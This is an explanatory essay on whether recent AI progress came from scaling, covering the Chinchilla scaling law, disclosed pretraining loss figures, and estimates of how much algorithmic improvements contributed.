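A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it trains on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers measure the error. For example, they give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, say "chocolate". They do this for every piece of a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results to get the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next piece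 a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues. They fitted it to more than 400 models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the constants:

loss = E + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. More computing power can shrink only the other two terms. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

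Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that scale, the two shrinkable terms add up to 0.247. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need 100 times as much computing power and would reduce the sum to 0.124, which halves the part of the error that training can remove. A tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30 percent of that part, and a doubling removes about 10 percent. Each percentage applies only to what is left, so repeating the same increase reduces the error by less each time.

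These figures are good for showing the shape of the curve but not for budgeting a training run. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and found that the published constants had been rounded enough to bias the law's predictions.

Chinchilla also shows how a model can improve without scaling. Hoffmann's team calculated that an earlier model, Gopher, was too big for the computing power used to train it, and that a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as much text would do better with the same computing power. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text reduced the computing power needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for small models and 4 for very large ones.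 This wasn't scaling, since the computing power stayed the same, but hardly anyone would call it a new approach to AI either.

### Five sources of progress

In early 2025, "scaling" usually meant larger runs of pretraining, the initial training on text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines from fall 2024 announcing that scaling was dead, because companies were reportedly gaining too little from bigger runs. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and widely seen as disappointing, seemed to confirm this. Many respondents to AAAI's survey had probably read those headlines.

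Developers can also improve pretraining without enlarging it, by choosing better text or changing the network and the procedure that adjusts its parameters.

Reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning comes after pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming exercises, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. RL itself takes a lot of computing power, so developers can scale it too.

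A model that reasons at length uses more computing power on each question. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes this as trading computing for performance at the time of use, and thinks it has probably sped up AI progress. Reasoning at length works well mainly because reinforcement learning teaches the model to use the extra time well. A better harness can also give an unchanged model memory and tools, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

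| Source of progress | In use by March 2025? | Is it scaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Yes, as in GPT-4.5 | Yes |
| Better training methods and data | Earlier versions of them | No |
| RL on reasoning | Yes, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 | Introducing it was a new method; doing more of it is scaling |
| More computing per answer | Yes, in the same models | Yes, in a looser sense |
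| Harnesses with memory and tools | Simple ones | No |

All five existed in some form when AAAI published the survey, so they count as "current approaches" on a broad reading. A respondent who read the question that way and answered "unlikely" was doubting reasoning models as well. Progress since 2025 is harder to reconcile with that answer than with the same answer from a respondent who was thinking only of bigger pretraining runs.

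### Pretraining stalled and then resumed

AI companies normally keep their loss figures secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure when they set safety limits. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

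The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This table shows some of OpenAI's models, with scores on a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

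GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index Kaplan used. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's major attempt to improve a model through pretraining, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The index is Anthropic's own version of a public one, and Kaplan was using it to argue against a limit based on loss alone, but the gap is too large for the choice of index to explain.

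OpenAI's loss figures changed little for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's leading model when the *Nature* commentary appeared. To the extent that the commentary's case rests on OpenAI's models, then, bigger pretraining runs contributed little to what had changed since the survey. Anthropic's figures show a similar plateau a little earlier. Three successive Sonnet models, the last of them from February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. (Anthropic measures loss on different text, so its figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's.)

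Pretraining then improved quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the OpenAI data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. GPT-4o typically assigned the correct next piece of code a probability of about 40 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra assigns it about 47 percent. This difference applies to every piece of every program the model writes, so it matters more than its size suggests.

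Researchers measure loss before adding RL or a harness, so neither can explain a fall in it. A bigger training run, better data or a better algorithm could, and OpenAI's chart doesn't separate their effects. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use the computing power it had accumulated. On this account, much of the sudden improvement came from delayed scaling.

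The Chinchilla law suggests that scaling alone could account for the improvement. If all of the loss on OpenAI's test were reducible, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to Astra's 0.761 by scaling alone would take about 3 times the computing power. If only half of GPT-4o's loss were reducible, it would take about 12 times. Either increase is plausible for a company that had been adding data centers for two years. These estimates are rough, because Hoffmann's team fitted the law to older models and different text, and they don't show that scaling caused the improvement.

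Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz disagrees but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test set also consists entirely of OpenAI's own code, so it may be a poor guide to how well the models predict anything else.

### How much came from computing power

Before these disclosures, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had used public data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to estimate the contribution of better methods. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, then compared models within families of Meta's LLaMA. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in the computing power used, so the comparison shows how much capability computing power adds on its own. Ho and colleagues then measured how much the best models had improved each year beyond what their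 computing power could explain.

They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. In their units, the best models had been gaining 0.55 a year, and would have gained about 0.3 with no increase in computing power. Better methods would therefore account for slightly more than half of the progress.

However, their estimates range from no improvement in efficiency to a fiftyfold improvement each year. The corresponding yearly gain in capability is between 0.1 and 0.5, so the share due to better methods could be anything from about 18 to 91 percent. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only three model families to work with. The method also counts everything that the computing used in training doesn't explain as "algorithms", which would include the benefit of letting a model reason longer before it answers.

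Kaplan is more definite, saying that most of the growth in capability over the past few years has come from algorithmic progress, according to 机器之心. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That limit is about 170 times what Chinchilla took, but lower than outsiders had generally assumed. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

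Kaplan knows far more about how these models were trained than Ho's team could. But an upper limit for 2026 doesn't show how much the computing power used in training has grown since 2025, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures for its older models. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 10^25 operations, for example, a 2026 model could have used almost ten times as many and still come in below the limit. The claim also covers only most of the year's models, which may not include the largest. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful lines, could have exceeded the limit without making the claim false. The limit does include RL, as the post notes.

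Companies need computing power not just for training runs but also for experiments, RL and generating training data, so Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An algorithm that cuts the cost of a training run by 90 percent may have taken thousands of smaller runs to find. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that his colleague Sam McCandlish credits better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains but still regards computing power as essential to the research.

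Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may be better selection and filtering of text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using various combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

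Together, the two improvements multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year, well below the sixfold of Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han left out RL, which would account for some of the difference. Their models were also tiny, trained with at most 10^19 operations, and some methods help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A network design that activates only some of its parts for each input might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. In such a case, the gain depends on both the algorithm and the scale, so it can't be credited to either alone.

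### A new method or more of the same

The doubters have a good case that events proved them right. Pretraining at OpenAI had almost stopped improving when AAAI surveyed its community, and models trained with RL soon outclassed GPT-4.5, the company's best attempt to push it further. Ho and colleagues themselves call the arrival of reasoning models a "paradigm shift". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and RL were becoming important.

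The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of progress of each company's models roughly doubled once, in 2024 for OpenAI and only in late 2025 for Anthropic. If the cause was reinforcement learning on reasoning, which the two companies began using at different times, the speedup looks more like the effect of an invention than of steadily growing data centers.

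RL also seems to have helped most where developers applied it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there didn't accelerate because recent RL hadn't focused on that kind of setting. This is only one test, but a doubter would expect such uneven gains from a method that teaches particular skills.

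The opposite case starts from the fact that the models of 2026 are still neural networks that learn to predict text and then receive further training. Pachocki writes that the many techniques used in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. In Raschka's similar account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. On this view, o3 outperformed GPT-4o by making better use of what GPT-4o had already learned.

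RL has also been scaled up. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that recent progress on long tasks came from a rapid increase in the computing power used for RL, which was catching up with the amount used for pretraining. RL on reasoning was already in use when AAAI published its survey, so using far more computing power for it afterwards counts as scaling up a current approach.

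Both cases are partly right because they address different doubts. The evidence supports the doubt that bigger pretraining runs would be enough, at least for the period up to GPT-5.2. There is much less support for the view that neural networks would need a large symbolic component or a fundamentally different design. The known improvements are mostly better data, more RL, longer reasoning and better software around the model, all of which a researcher from early 2025 would recognize.

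No leading company kept its methods fixed, so it is harder to say what scaling alone would have achieved. At sixfold a year, 20 months of better methods are equivalent to about a twentyfold increase in computing power. A company that had kept using the methods of March 2025 might therefore have matched the models of November 2026 by spending 20 times as much on training, which would be extremely expensive but conceivable. This assumes that computing power can substitute for a missing method, and the doubters have good reason to say that it can't for continual learning.

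Some of this could be settled with data that the companies already have. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss figures plotted against training compute instead of time. Scaling would explain the improvement in pretraining if the 2026 models lay further along the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, while better methods would explain it if they lay well below that curve. A company could also train two models with the same large budget, one using the recipe and data of March 2025 and the other using those of 2026. To test Pachocki's view, it could apply the latest RL to an old model, such as the one underlying GPT-4. If most of the gain appeared, the old model would have had the ability all along and lacked only a better way to use it.

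Even these experiments wouldn't show whether the new methods were the kind of breakthrough the doubters had in mind. Outsiders would need to know what the methods are to judge that. METR came close to knowing when Anthropic gave it access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.
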